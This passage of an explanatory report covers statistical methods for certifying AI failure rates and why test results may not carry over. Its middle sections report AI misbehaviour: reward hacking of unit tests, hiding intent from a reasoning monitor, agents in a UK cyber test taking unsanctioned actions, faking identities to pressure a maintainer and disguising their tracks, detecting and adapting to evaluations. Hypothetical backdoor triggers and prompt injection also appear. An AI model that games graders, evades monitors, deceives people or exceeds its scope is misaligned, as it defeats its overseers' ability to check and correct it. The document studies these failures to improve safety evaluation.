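4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise limits how much any answer can reveal about individual holdout examples, so the analyst can't tailor a model to them. The analyst can ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted models grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout reported an accuracy close to the true 50%. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 attributes that did carry information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

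Thresholdout is a poor fit for rare failures, though. It guarantees that each answer lies within some tolerance of the truth, and a claim about a 0.1% failure rate needs a tolerance of around 0.1 percentage points. For 100 questions, a budget of one and 95% confidence, the theorem requires a holdout of about 14 billion examples. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the theorem's constants for direct use, and their own experiment used looser settings, but a developer who does the same loses the theorem's guarantee.

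Their second method, SparseValidate, reveals only a yes or a no, which makes it much better for certification. Suppose an independent tester keeps the tests secret and reports only "pass" or "fail". The developer retrains after each fail, stops at the first pass, and has agreed to a limit of 20 attempts. A twentieth attempt can happen only after 19 fails, so the developer could in principle have written down in advance what to build at each attempt. The correction for 20 candidates therefore applies, and about 6,000 tests are enough. For 100 attempts, about 7,600 are needed. If the tester also revealed which tasks the assistant failed, there would be so many possible sequences of feedback that this argument would give no useful bound.

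This suggests splitting the tests into two sets. The developer can study the first set as closely as they like, since failures are the best guide to what needs fixing. Someone else can keep the second set hidden and report only pass or fail.

### Choosing a setting and certifying it on the same data

Sometimes the developer has finished training and only needs to choose a setting. Suppose the office assistant estimates the chance that an action will destroy wanted work, and asks the user first whenever the estimate is above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the assistant ask less often but also makes it more likely to destroy wanted work without asking, so the developer wants the highest threshold that is still safe enough.

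Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, set out a way to choose the threshold and certify it with the same calibration data, which must be separate from the training data:

1. List the possible settings, and choose the highest acceptable failure rate $\alpha$ and the tolerated chance of error $\delta$.
2. For each setting, start from the hypothesis that its failure rate is above $\alpha$. Calculate a p-value from the calibration data, which measures how surprising such good results would be if the hypothesis were true. For $n$ tests without a failure, the p-value is $(1-\alpha)^n$.
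3. Accept settings by a rule that keeps the total chance of accepting any bad one below $\delta$.
4. Use any accepted setting.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every accepted setting is good, so in the last step the developer can safely reuse the calibration data to pick the one that leads to the fewest questions. If no setting is accepted, the method certifies nothing.

The simplest rule for step 3 is the Bonferroni correction, which accepts a setting when its p-value is at most $\delta$ divided by the number of settings. For clean runs this is the same as the correction for $k$ candidates, so 20 thresholds would need about 6,000 tests.

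When the developer knows beforehand which settings are likely to be safest, Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend fixed sequence testing. The developer tests each threshold in turn against the full $\delta$, starting with the most cautious, and stops at the first that doesn't qualify. The procedure can accept a bad setting only if it accepts the first bad one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. So 2,995 clean tests are enough however long the list is. The developer must fix the order without looking at the calibration data. A poor order doesn't invalidate the certificate, but the procedure may stop before it reaches the useful settings.

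The method offers no protection if a developer dislikes the result, retrains the assistant and repeats the procedure on the same calibration data. This adaptive reuse needs the same precautions as before.

### Certifying from the training data itself

The scenario approach doesn't need separate test data. It grew from work by Calafiore and Campi in 2005 and 2006, according to *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023), and was first used in optimisation under uncertainty. An engineer collects sample scenarios, finds the best design that works in all of them, and then bounds the probability that the design will fail in a new scenario. In *On the connection between compression learning and scenario based optimization* (2014), Margellos, Prandini and Lygeros showed that finding this bound amounts to a learning problem.

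The bound comes from compression. A compression set is a subset of the training data that would have produced the same result as the whole. Suppose the developer trains an assistant on 3,000 tasks, and training on 10 of them would have produced the same assistant. The other 2,990 tasks had no influence on it, so they serve as tests if it handles them all correctly.

The other 2,990 tasks don't count as ordinary tests, because the developer learned which 10 mattered only by looking at the data. There are about $1.6\times10^{28}$ ways to choose 10 tasks from 3,000, and each could have produced a different assistant. Using that number as $k$ in the correction for many candidates gives a 95% bound of about 2.2%, if the developer fixed the size of the set in advance. Newer results are tighter. For methods with a technical property called preference, *Learning by Compression* (2026) gives a bound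 equal to the compression set's share of the data, here 10 in 3,000 or 0.33%, plus a margin. It bounds the probability that a new example would change the compression set, so it covers failures only if every failure would cause such a change.

Ordinary neural network training does not produce a small compression set, since every example affects the weights a little. Paccagnan and colleagues devised an algorithm called Pick-to-Learn that builds one. According to *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024), the algorithm tests an initial model on all the data, moves the example with the largest error into the compression set, trains the model on that set and tests it again, repeating until the model makes no errors on the remaining examples. No compression scheme existed for deep neural networks before Pick-to-Learn, according to *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025).

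In *Data-driven certificate synthesis* (2026), Rickard, Abate and Margellos used these ideas to check physical systems whose equations are unknown. They recorded sample trajectories and used them to train a function. If the function's values meet certain conditions along a trajectory, the system avoids unsafe states on that trajectory. The size of the compression set bounds the probability that the function will fail on a new trajectory. An earlier method also avoided separate validation data, but it needed a known limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can change, and its guarantees weakened exponentially as the number of variables grew.

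This makes sense when each example is expensive, as with flight tests. It's less attractive for a language model that can attempt thousands of office tasks overnight. Pick-to-Learn retrains the model repeatedly, and a complicated task may need a large compression set. Even if the set held only 10 tasks, its share of the training tasks alone would exceed 0.1% until the developer had 10,000 of them, whereas 2,995 fresh tests of the finished model would be enough.

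### Fresh data doesn't fix a flawed oracle

All these methods deal with a model that did well on particular examples by luck or by fitting them too closely. They can't help when the oracle rewards the wrong thing, because a model can satisfy a flawed oracle on every new example too. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes the flawed criterion as a proxy for the true objective. A standard learning guarantee covers new examples scored by the same proxy, and the paper points out that the gap between proxy and objective can remain even when the statistical and optimisation errors are zero.

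Training also makes an oracle's known error rate unreliable. Suppose an untrained assistant destroys files without approval on 1% of tasks, and the oracle catches 90% of these cases. If the assistant is then trained against the oracle until every detectable case disappears, only the failures that the oracle can't detect remain, on 0.1% of tasks. A tester who still assumes that the oracle misses 10% of failures could run 3 million fresh tests, see no failures, and conclude that the failure rate is below about 1.1 in a million. The true rate would be about 900 times that bound. It could rise further if the undetectable kind of deletion is a quick way to finish tasks, because training would then reward it.

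In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe training a reasoning model on programming tasks and rewarding it when its code passed automatic tests. The model learned to exploit a bug that let it exit the program before all the tests had run, and to raise an exception that made the testing software skip the tests. Neither trick depends on the programming problem, so the model would also have scored very well on new problems with the same grader.

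The researchers then added a second oracle, a language model that monitored the agent's written reasoning. The agent lost reward when this monitor spotted an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the agent still cheated at a significant rate but stopped revealing its intention in the reasoning. So a monitor that catches cheating can become much less useful once the developer trains against it. Similarly, a better oracle held back for the final test provides independent evidence only while nobody uses its verdicts to improve the model.

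*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* summarises a formal result that reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in unintended ways, is inevitable for agents with limited computing power in large state spaces. This is a reason to expect gaps in any practical grader, but a developer can't use it to predict how often a particular model will exploit them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give mathematics as an exception. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success, a system can pass only by doing what was intended.

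For other tasks, they propose writing many separate requirements, training on some and testing on the rest. Each requirement has its own scoring method, distribution of examples and pass mark. For the office assistant, one requirement might cover overwritten spreadsheets and another shared folders. If the developer draws the requirements at random from a larger population, they can use the held-back ones to check whether success extends to requirements not used in training.

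The number of tests follows from a version of the zero-failure bound. To show that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requirements are missed by more than a margin $\gamma$, the developer draws

$$\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\ \text{requirements, with}\ \frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}\ \text{examples of each}$$

and the model must pass them all. With $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ both at 10% and 95% confidence, that takes 60 new requirements and 35 examples of each, or 2,100 tests. This certificate is much coarser than the ones for a single failure rate, since a tenth of the requirements could still be badly violated. Reducing the margin to 1 percentage point takes the total to about 208,000.

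The harder part is finding a suitable population of requirements. If all 60 requirements use the same disk-comparison program, they all miss the same cloud deletions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could generate requirements, but acknowledge that it may overlook the same problems as the model under test. They also warn that near-duplicates can make a long list look more thorough than it is. If the developer changes the model after seeing how it did on the held-back requirements, the certificate no longer holds without further independent evaluation.

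### Testing the training process instead of the model

In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai (2025), a safety researcher at OpenAI, suggests testing the process that produces a model. This process is the code and everything else people wrote to turn data into a finished model, including any techniques for making it behave. A developer would run the whole process in many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated people and program for deciding whether the resulting model failed. Failure could mean making unfair decisions or taking control of the simulated world.

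If the environments are drawn independently from some distribution, the zero-failure bound applies, with each whole training run counting as one test. If a process succeeds in all 299 environments tested, we can say with 95% confidence that its chance of producing a failure in the next one drawn is less than 1%. *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) analysed a similar structure for ordinary classifiers. In its model, a learner trains on data from several domains, such as road signs from several American states, and has to do well on domains it has never seen.

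Testing the process has an advantage when tests guide the training. If the process includes training 1,000 candidates, testing them and keeping the best, any errors this selection causes will show up in the simulated environments, so the developer doesn't need to correct for the selection. A flawed grader inside the process will also show up, provided that the environment's own failure criterion is better than the grader. The simulations can also continue until a disaster occurs, which nobody could allow in a real test. But if the developer keeps adjusting the process until it passes, the developer is selecting among processes, and the correction for $k$ applies to the number of processes tried.

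The guarantee covers new environments drawn from the chosen distribution, while the developer cares about one environment, the real world. Kalai acknowledges this and wants a distribution broad enough that the real world is a plausible draw from it. He argues that a wide range of simulations is safer than one detailed simulation that could be wrong. That seems right, but a plausible draw can still be an unusual one. A process that fails in 1% of environments might fail in exactly those where people rely heavily on AI systems, as they do in the real world. Running the process again in the real world wouldn't average this out, because every new model would face the same conditions.

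The approach is also currently too expensive for large models, since 299 environments would require 299 complete training runs. Small models would be cheaper, but the developer would have to assume that a process that works for small models also works for large ones. Kalai did not fully state the theorem and said there was no paper on the proposal. He listed efficiency as an open problem, along with simulators that are too strict or too simple, and the difficulty of getting developers to adopt the approach.

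## When do test results fail to carry over to real use?

A statistical certificate covers future tasks only if they come from the distribution the developer sampled. After release, the tasks may change, attackers may look for tasks the model gets wrong, and the model's own actions may create situations the tests never included. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

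### Inputs change after release

A failure rate is an average over many kinds of task. If $w_j$ is the share of tasks of kind $j$, and the model fails on a fraction $r_j$ of them, the overall failure rate is

$$r=\sum_j w_j r_j$$

Freezing the model does nothing to fix the shares, which depend on what people ask for.

Suppose that one office task in 1,000 involves moving files to a new storage provider. The assistant loses a file in 10% of these moves and never fails at anything else. Its failure rate is 0.1% × 10%, or 0.01%, and it has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests, since only about three of them would be moves. Then the firm changes its storage provider, and one task in ten is a move. The failure rate rises to 10% × 10%, or 1%. The model is the same, and the test was sound when the developer ran it, but at 10,000 tasks a day the firm goes from losing one file a day to losing a hundred.

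If no kind of task is more than a hundred times as common in real use as in the test, the failure rate can't be more than a hundred times as high. This limit doesn't apply if real use includes kinds of task that had no chance of appearing in the test. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that such gaps are hard to avoid because the real world is hard to simulate, giving the example of the range of situations the CEO of Amazon might end up in. He also pointed out that the world can change in response to the system. For instance, once office staff trust the assistant, they may stop keeping their own backups, and a deletion they could once have reversed becomes permanent.

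### Two networks with the same score

Good results on familiar tasks are limited evidence of how a model will behave on unfamiliar ones, because there are usually many ways to achieve them. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains that training data rarely single out one solution, a problem known as underspecification. Many different settings of a network's weights can fit the data equally well but compute the answers in different ways, so the resulting networks can behave differently on other data.

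For example, an assistant might follow the rule "leave alone whatever the user has just edited." If the tests put only recently edited files at risk, it will pass them all, just like an assistant that always asks before destroying anything. The two behave differently only when the files at risk are ones the user hasn't edited recently, such as an old archive.

More data of the same kind won't separate these two rules if they always agree on it. Even when the data do favour the right rule slightly, training might still prefer a simpler wrong one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take this point from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks generalise. Under certain technical conditions, Bayesian inference from $n$ examples favours solution $U$ over solution $V$ by log-odds of approximately

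$$n(\ell_V-\ell_U)+(\lambda_V-\lambda_U)\ln n$$

Here $\ell$ is a solution's average error on the data, and $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. Suppose the recent-edits rule has an error 0.001 higher than the rule of always asking but a complexity 10 lower. The formula favours the recent-edits rule until there are about 117,000 examples. But the formula describes Bayesian inference with large amounts of data, and it's only a hypothesis that ordinary neural network training makes the same trade-off.

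Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that standard testing can't provide enough assurance for widely deployed, generally intelligent systems, and that researchers need to understand the systems' internal structure. This is a good argument against extending a certificate to new kinds of task, but the original certificate still holds, because a bound on the sampled tasks is valid whichever rule the assistant has learned.

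### People search for inputs that cause failure

A bound on the failure rate in ordinary tasks is almost no guide to the failure rate under attack, because attackers search for the bad inputs that ordinary users run into only by accident. If one input in a million causes a failure, an attacker who tries a million at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a clever attacker who learns from each reply will need far fewer. The attacker can then send the same input every time. The bound still holds for ordinary tasks.

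The attacker doesn't even need an account with the assistant, because they can hide instructions in a document or web page that it will later read. This is called prompt injection. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cyber test in which an AI agent tried to plant malicious instructions where it reasoned that other automated systems might read and follow them. An AI office assistant that reads incoming email could encounter such instructions on any working day.

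Developers can search for failures before real use through adversarial training. A person or program (the adversary) looks for inputs that make the model fail, the developer trains the model on them, and the two repeat the process. Filan had assumed that training wouldn't provide strong enough guarantees about behaviour in real use. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that it wouldn't by default but thought that adversarial training might. He suggested that if the adversary is clever enough, the model is unlikely to encounter an input in the adversary's search space and fail on it. He presented this as a strong argument but not a proof.

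In one of Filan's own examples, a system behaves well in training but acts differently once it sees the two large primes whose product is the 617-digit number RSA-2048. Nobody in 2020 could work out what those primes were, so no tester could have supplied that input, though the real world will eventually contain it. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication, but finding them by guessing is infeasible because there are more than $10^{305}$ primes of about the right size.

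The two primes are strings of digits, so in one sense they are in the search space of any adversary that can enter text. Shah's claim fails on that reading, because the adversary would never find the primes and the model would still fail when it eventually received them. The claim is much more plausible if the search space contains only inputs that the adversary could realistically find, but then the guarantee doesn't cover the RSA trigger. Filan replied that a good enough adversary would need considerable insight into how the system works. An adversary that could locate the check inside the network wouldn't need the primes, since it could force the check to succeed and observe what the model did.

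Filan's RSA trigger was hypothetical, and most failures are probably much easier to find. Shah's argument is useful for those, but the developer needs evidence that the adversary is good at finding them, since one that merely guesses may need about as many attempts as there are possible inputs to find a single hidden exception. For example, the developer can train 50 copies of the assistant, each with a different hidden trigger, and count how many the adversary discovers. If it finds all 50, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it finds at least 94% of triggers of that kind.

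### The model's own actions change what it meets

Tests usually start each task from a clean copy of the disk, but in an office an AI assistant starts from whatever its earlier tasks left behind. Suppose it leaves a temporary copy of a folder on the disk in 1% of tasks. When a task starts with a stray copy on the disk, the assistant has a 1% chance of deleting the wrong version, and otherwise it never fails. It would pass any number of tests on clean disks. In an office where nobody removes stray copies, the chance that there is at least one is 63% after 100 tasks and over 99% after 500, so the failure rate rises from zero to about 1%.

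The developer could catch this by testing a whole month of work at a time. But each month would then count as one test, so a bound of 0.1% would require about 3,000 simulated months.

In AISI's cyber test, agents' actions in one run affected later runs. The institute gave agents built on seven models a hacking challenge on two simulated networks and ran it 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

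Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%, with a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of roughly 4% to 15%. That rate is an average over very different models. AISI attributes two of the actions to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the remaining nine runs were of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10% to 36% |
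| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 4% to 15% |

These intervals are probably too narrow because they assume independent runs. Later agents reused what earlier ones had left, and most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent.

The 4% to 15% interval also applies only to this mix of models attempting this challenge, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. The public can't use the models in this configuration. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without exceeding its scope. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts, so the interval doesn't estimate the chance that an office assistant will exceed its scope.

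Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. That is about 2 in 100,000, while AISI's rate is nearly 4,000 times higher. But Anthropic's test environment was supposed to have no internet access, and the incidents happened because of a misconfiguration. Many of the other runs may have given the models no way to leave the test environment, in which case they show little about what the models would have done if they could. The two counts also use different definitions of an incident.

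### The model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, matters for a certificate if the model also behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose the assistant recognises a share $s$ of the tests and never fails those, but fails at a rate of $r$ on the other tests and in real use. This has the same effect as an oracle that misses a share $s$ of failures at random, so the developer has to divide the usual bound by $1-s$.

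If an assistant passes all 3,000 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is 0.10% if it recognises none of them as tests, 0.18% if it recognises 45%, and 1% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises them all, the tests provide no bound. These bounds assume that whether the assistant recognises a test is unrelated to whether it would otherwise have failed it. If it mainly recognises the tests that would otherwise lead it to misbehave, the true failure rate could be much higher.

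Researchers have measured how well models recognize tests by showing them transcripts and asking which came from tests rather than real use. They often report the result as an AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In 2025 Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

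Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *EvalDetectBench* and tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because questions that work well on one model can work badly on another. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues regard these scores as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked probably won't do so by itself. This assumes the models answered honestly, which the researchers didn't test.

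AISI has tried to build tests that models can't distinguish from real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026) reproduced the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and had another model simulate the user and the computer's responses. They showed models a real session alongside a simulated one and asked which was the test. On ordinary coding tasks, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right only 62% of the time. But when the simulated task gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model they tried judged it more test-like than real work.

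This case is difficult for the adjusted bounds because the models recognised the tests that mattered most. Souly and colleagues point out that some of the models' suspicion comes from the task itself. If real tasks of the same kind would arouse the same suspicion, the test is still a reasonable guide to real use. They found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but acknowledged that a model might hold back until it was confident it would not be caught, or "await some other trigger".

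An easier approach is to count how often a model mentions being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) shows why a low count isn't reassuring. It cites AISI figures for two successive versions of Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5%. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer who looked only at mentions would have concluded that the problem was going away.

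A model's internal activity might reveal that it recognizes a test even when its output doesn't mention one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports an internal signal in each of six open models that separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign of this awareness. However, the signal hardly predicted which outputs would mention a test. The test prompts came from a benchmark and the others from real chats, so the signal may partly reflect differences in style.

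Donnelly and colleagues tested such methods more directly. They trained a model to put the symbol § in its answer when it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict from the model's internal activity whether the symbol would appear. None of the three families of methods they tried predicted it reliably. The model relied heavily on exam-style cues. When they told it that it belonged to the fictional family of models that use the symbol, it marked 99.7% of questions from a multiple-choice knowledge test, but only 5% of harmful requests from a safety test and 14.8% of real conversations.

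The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Donnelly and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which similar edits had little or no effect on open models' answers. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often.

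A model can also mistake real use for a test. In the Anthropic incidents, according to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 correctly worked out that it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Telling models that they may be in a test at any time could therefore make some of them less careful.

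### Restoring the link to real use

The most direct remedy is to draw the tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers argue that ordinary test suites can be too narrow to show how often a new model will misbehave after release, and that simulated deployment, which replays real conversations with the new model, estimates this better. They still use conventional stress tests for rare dangers. Real conversations give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, but replaying them doesn't remove every clue. Even when Li and colleagues replaced as many as the last nine messages of real conversations with new ones from the model under test, how test-like a conversation seemed still depended on which family of models had written the original.

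A staged release can reveal how people use the model in new ways, which replayed conversations can't because they come from the past. Suppose the developer first lets the assistant do 1,000 real tasks, checks the results, and continues only if there were no failures. Each later stage is as large as all the earlier ones together, so the checks come at 1,000 tasks, 2,000, 4,000 and so on. If a 5% chance of error is split across ten checks, $n$ clean tasks give an upper bound of about $5.3/n$ on the failure rate, so the developer can expect at most about five failures in the next $n$ tasks. The tenth check, at 512,000 clean tasks, would support a bound of about 1 in 97,000.

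Staged release works only if early users resemble later ones, which may not be true if the early users are cautious volunteers. It also exposes real people to failures, which is acceptable when the harm is a lost spreadsheet but not when it is a disaster. A model that behaves well until it has a better opportunity to misbehave could also pass every early stage.

Monitoring shows when the original evidence no longer applies. In the storage example, file moves went from 0.1% of tasks to 10%. An alarm that goes off at three or more moves in 100 tasks would go off by chance in only about one batch in 6,700 before the change, and in 99.8% of batches after it. This would detect the change much sooner than waiting for failures, since each batch would contain only about one failure. Speed also matters when monitoring agents. AISI's agents acted between 25 and 28 July 2026, but its general security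 monitoring raised the alarm only on the 28th. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since introduced real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls, and can now resume most of its testing.

The developer can also certify a narrower range of uses. A certificate for the office assistant might cover only 20 listed kinds of task, on the firm's own disks and with a fixed set of tools. If the assistant passes about 6,000 tests of each kind without a failure, or 120,000 in total, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% on every kind. The bound holds for any mixture of the 20, even if file moves become a hundred times more common. The tasks within each kind must stay similar to those tested, and ordinary software should pass anything outside the list to a person.

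The tests must also include the behaviour that the certificate covers. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) audits existing benchmarks against eight criteria. A benchmark scores zero on the first if it treats every request as fixed and complete and never tests how the model handles ambiguity. Such a benchmark would be of little use for certifying an assistant that has to ask before it deletes anything.

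## Which assumptions let tests speak for untested inputs?

A sampling bound doesn't guarantee that the model handles any particular input correctly. But if someone has proved how the model's behavior on untested inputs relates to its behavior on tested ones, the same tests support much stronger claims, sometimes about every input in a region.

### Models whose output can't change quickly

The simplest fact of this kind is a limit on sensitivity. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ per unit of change in the input:

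$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\,\|x-y\|\quad\text{for all } x,y$$

For example, a small network might set a car's braking force from five measurements, such as speed and distance to the car ahead, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The force must never exceed some limit. The developer tests the network at one point and finds the force at least 0.5 below the limit. If someone has proved that $L$ is 10, with the size of a change defined as the largest change in any one measurement, then changing every measurement by up to 0.05 can raise the force by at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. This one test therefore shows that the force stays within the limit for all inputs within 0.05 of the tested point.

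Ten test values, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, come within 0.05 of every possible value of one measurement. Testing all combinations for five measurements takes $10^5$, or 100,000 tests. In general, with a safety margin $m$ and $d$ inputs, the number of tests is

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{L}{2m}\right\rceil^{d}$$

If the network passes every test with the required margin, the developer has proved a claim about every input in the range. The claim holds even if traffic changes or someone deliberately attacks the network, provided the measurements stay in range.

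The grid matters because, if the developer drew the tests at random instead, each test might have only a 1 in 3.2 million chance of hitting a bad input in a corner of the range. The developer would then need about 9.6 million tests to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

The number of tests grows exponentially with the number of values in the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so the same grid would need $10^{150{,}528}$ tests. The number of tests also depends on how distance is measured. If $L$ limits the change per unit of straight-line distance, the corners of each grid cell are further from its centre, so even the braking network needs 23 values per measurement, or about 6.4 million tests.

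The developer also has to prove the value of $L$. Estimating it from the changes seen between test points would be circular, because the output could change much faster somewhere between them. Multiplying the most that each layer can stretch a change gives a safe upper bound, but for ordinary networks this bound is usually enormous. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) lists Lipschitz figures between about 52,000 and 196,000 for versions of ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier. With a margin of 0.5, even the lowest figure means that each test covers only inputs within about 0.00001 of the one tested.

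Researchers have therefore designed networks with a small $L$ built in. One run of such a network is enough to give a guarantee for each image as it arrives, without a grid. If "pedestrian" leads the next-best answer by a score of $m$, and that lead can change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, then no change smaller than $m/L$ can alter the answer.

The main criticism of these networks has been that they perform poorly on large datasets. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes a design with about a billion parameters that improved on earlier work on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The improvement was 8% when the guarantee had to cover changes up to size 1, and 3% when it had to cover only much smaller changes. More training data also helps, but with diminishing returns. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of the field, cites Prach and Lampert's finding that, on a set of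 small images, each doubling of the training data added about 5% to the share of images classified correctly with a guarantee.

None of this transfers easily to the office assistant. "Delete the old drafts" and "don't delete the old drafts" differ by one word but require opposite actions, so a limit on how much the assistant's behaviour can change between such similar instructions would be undesirable.

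### Randomised smoothing

Adding random noise to copies of an input and taking a majority vote of any classifier's answers limits how sensitive the result is to changes in the input, even if the classifier's own Lipschitz constant is huge. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for this method with normally distributed noise. They wanted to protect against adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer.

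The smoothed classifier's answer is whichever class the original network would most often give if one kept adding fresh noise to the image. To certify an answer for one image:

1. Choose the noise level $\sigma$ and the tolerated chance of error $\alpha$.
2. Run the network on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and note the most common class.
3. Run it on many fresh noisy copies, such as 100,000, and count how many get that class.
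4. Use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a lower limit $p$ on the probability that a noisy copy gets that class.
5. If $p$ is above one half, return the class and the radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise, return no certificate.

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The second batch of copies has to be fresh because the first batch was used to select the class.

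The guarantee is that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within distance $R$. To see why, imagine the noisy copies as a cloud around the original image. Altering the image by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud by $r$. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how differently any network can treat them. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case, a network whose two classes meet at a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that network, the probability of the original class falls from $p$ to

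$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is above one half exactly when $r<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, in which case the original class still wins the vote. The formula groups all the other classes together. Bounding the runner-up class's probability separately can give a larger radius.

If all 100,000 copies agree and $\alpha$ is 0.001, the lower limit is $p=0.001^{1/100{,}000}$, or about 0.99993, and the radius is about $3.8\sigma$. With a million agreeing copies it would be about $4.35\sigma$, so ten times the work adds only 14%. More noise increases the radius but makes the image harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet:

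| Radius | Noise level $\sigma$ | Correct and certified at that radius | Correct without any alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

An alteration of size 1.0 could change one pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

The theorem covers every alteration within the radius, including those an attacker designs, and assumes nothing about the network. Only $p$ is estimated by sampling. The tester generates the noise and knows its distribution exactly, so this part of the certificate can't go out of date when users change their habits. Each certificate still has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a developer who certifies 10,000 images should allow for about ten mistakes.

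Estimates of how many future images will get a correct, certified answer are subject to the usual statistical limits. The ImageNet percentages come from 500 test images, so the 49% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points and applies only to similar photographs. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that existing methods don't achieve provable guarantees for such systems and recommend aiming for provable statistical ones. Smoothing can't offer more than a statistical guarantee for a car's camera either, since nobody knows beforehand which images the camera will capture.

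Computing time is another limit. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Getting the smoothed classifier's prediction from 100 noisy copies, without certifying it, took 0.15 seconds, but the program gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer for 1%. An attacker can raise this rate by altering images by slightly less than the certified radius, so that the vote is nearly tied.

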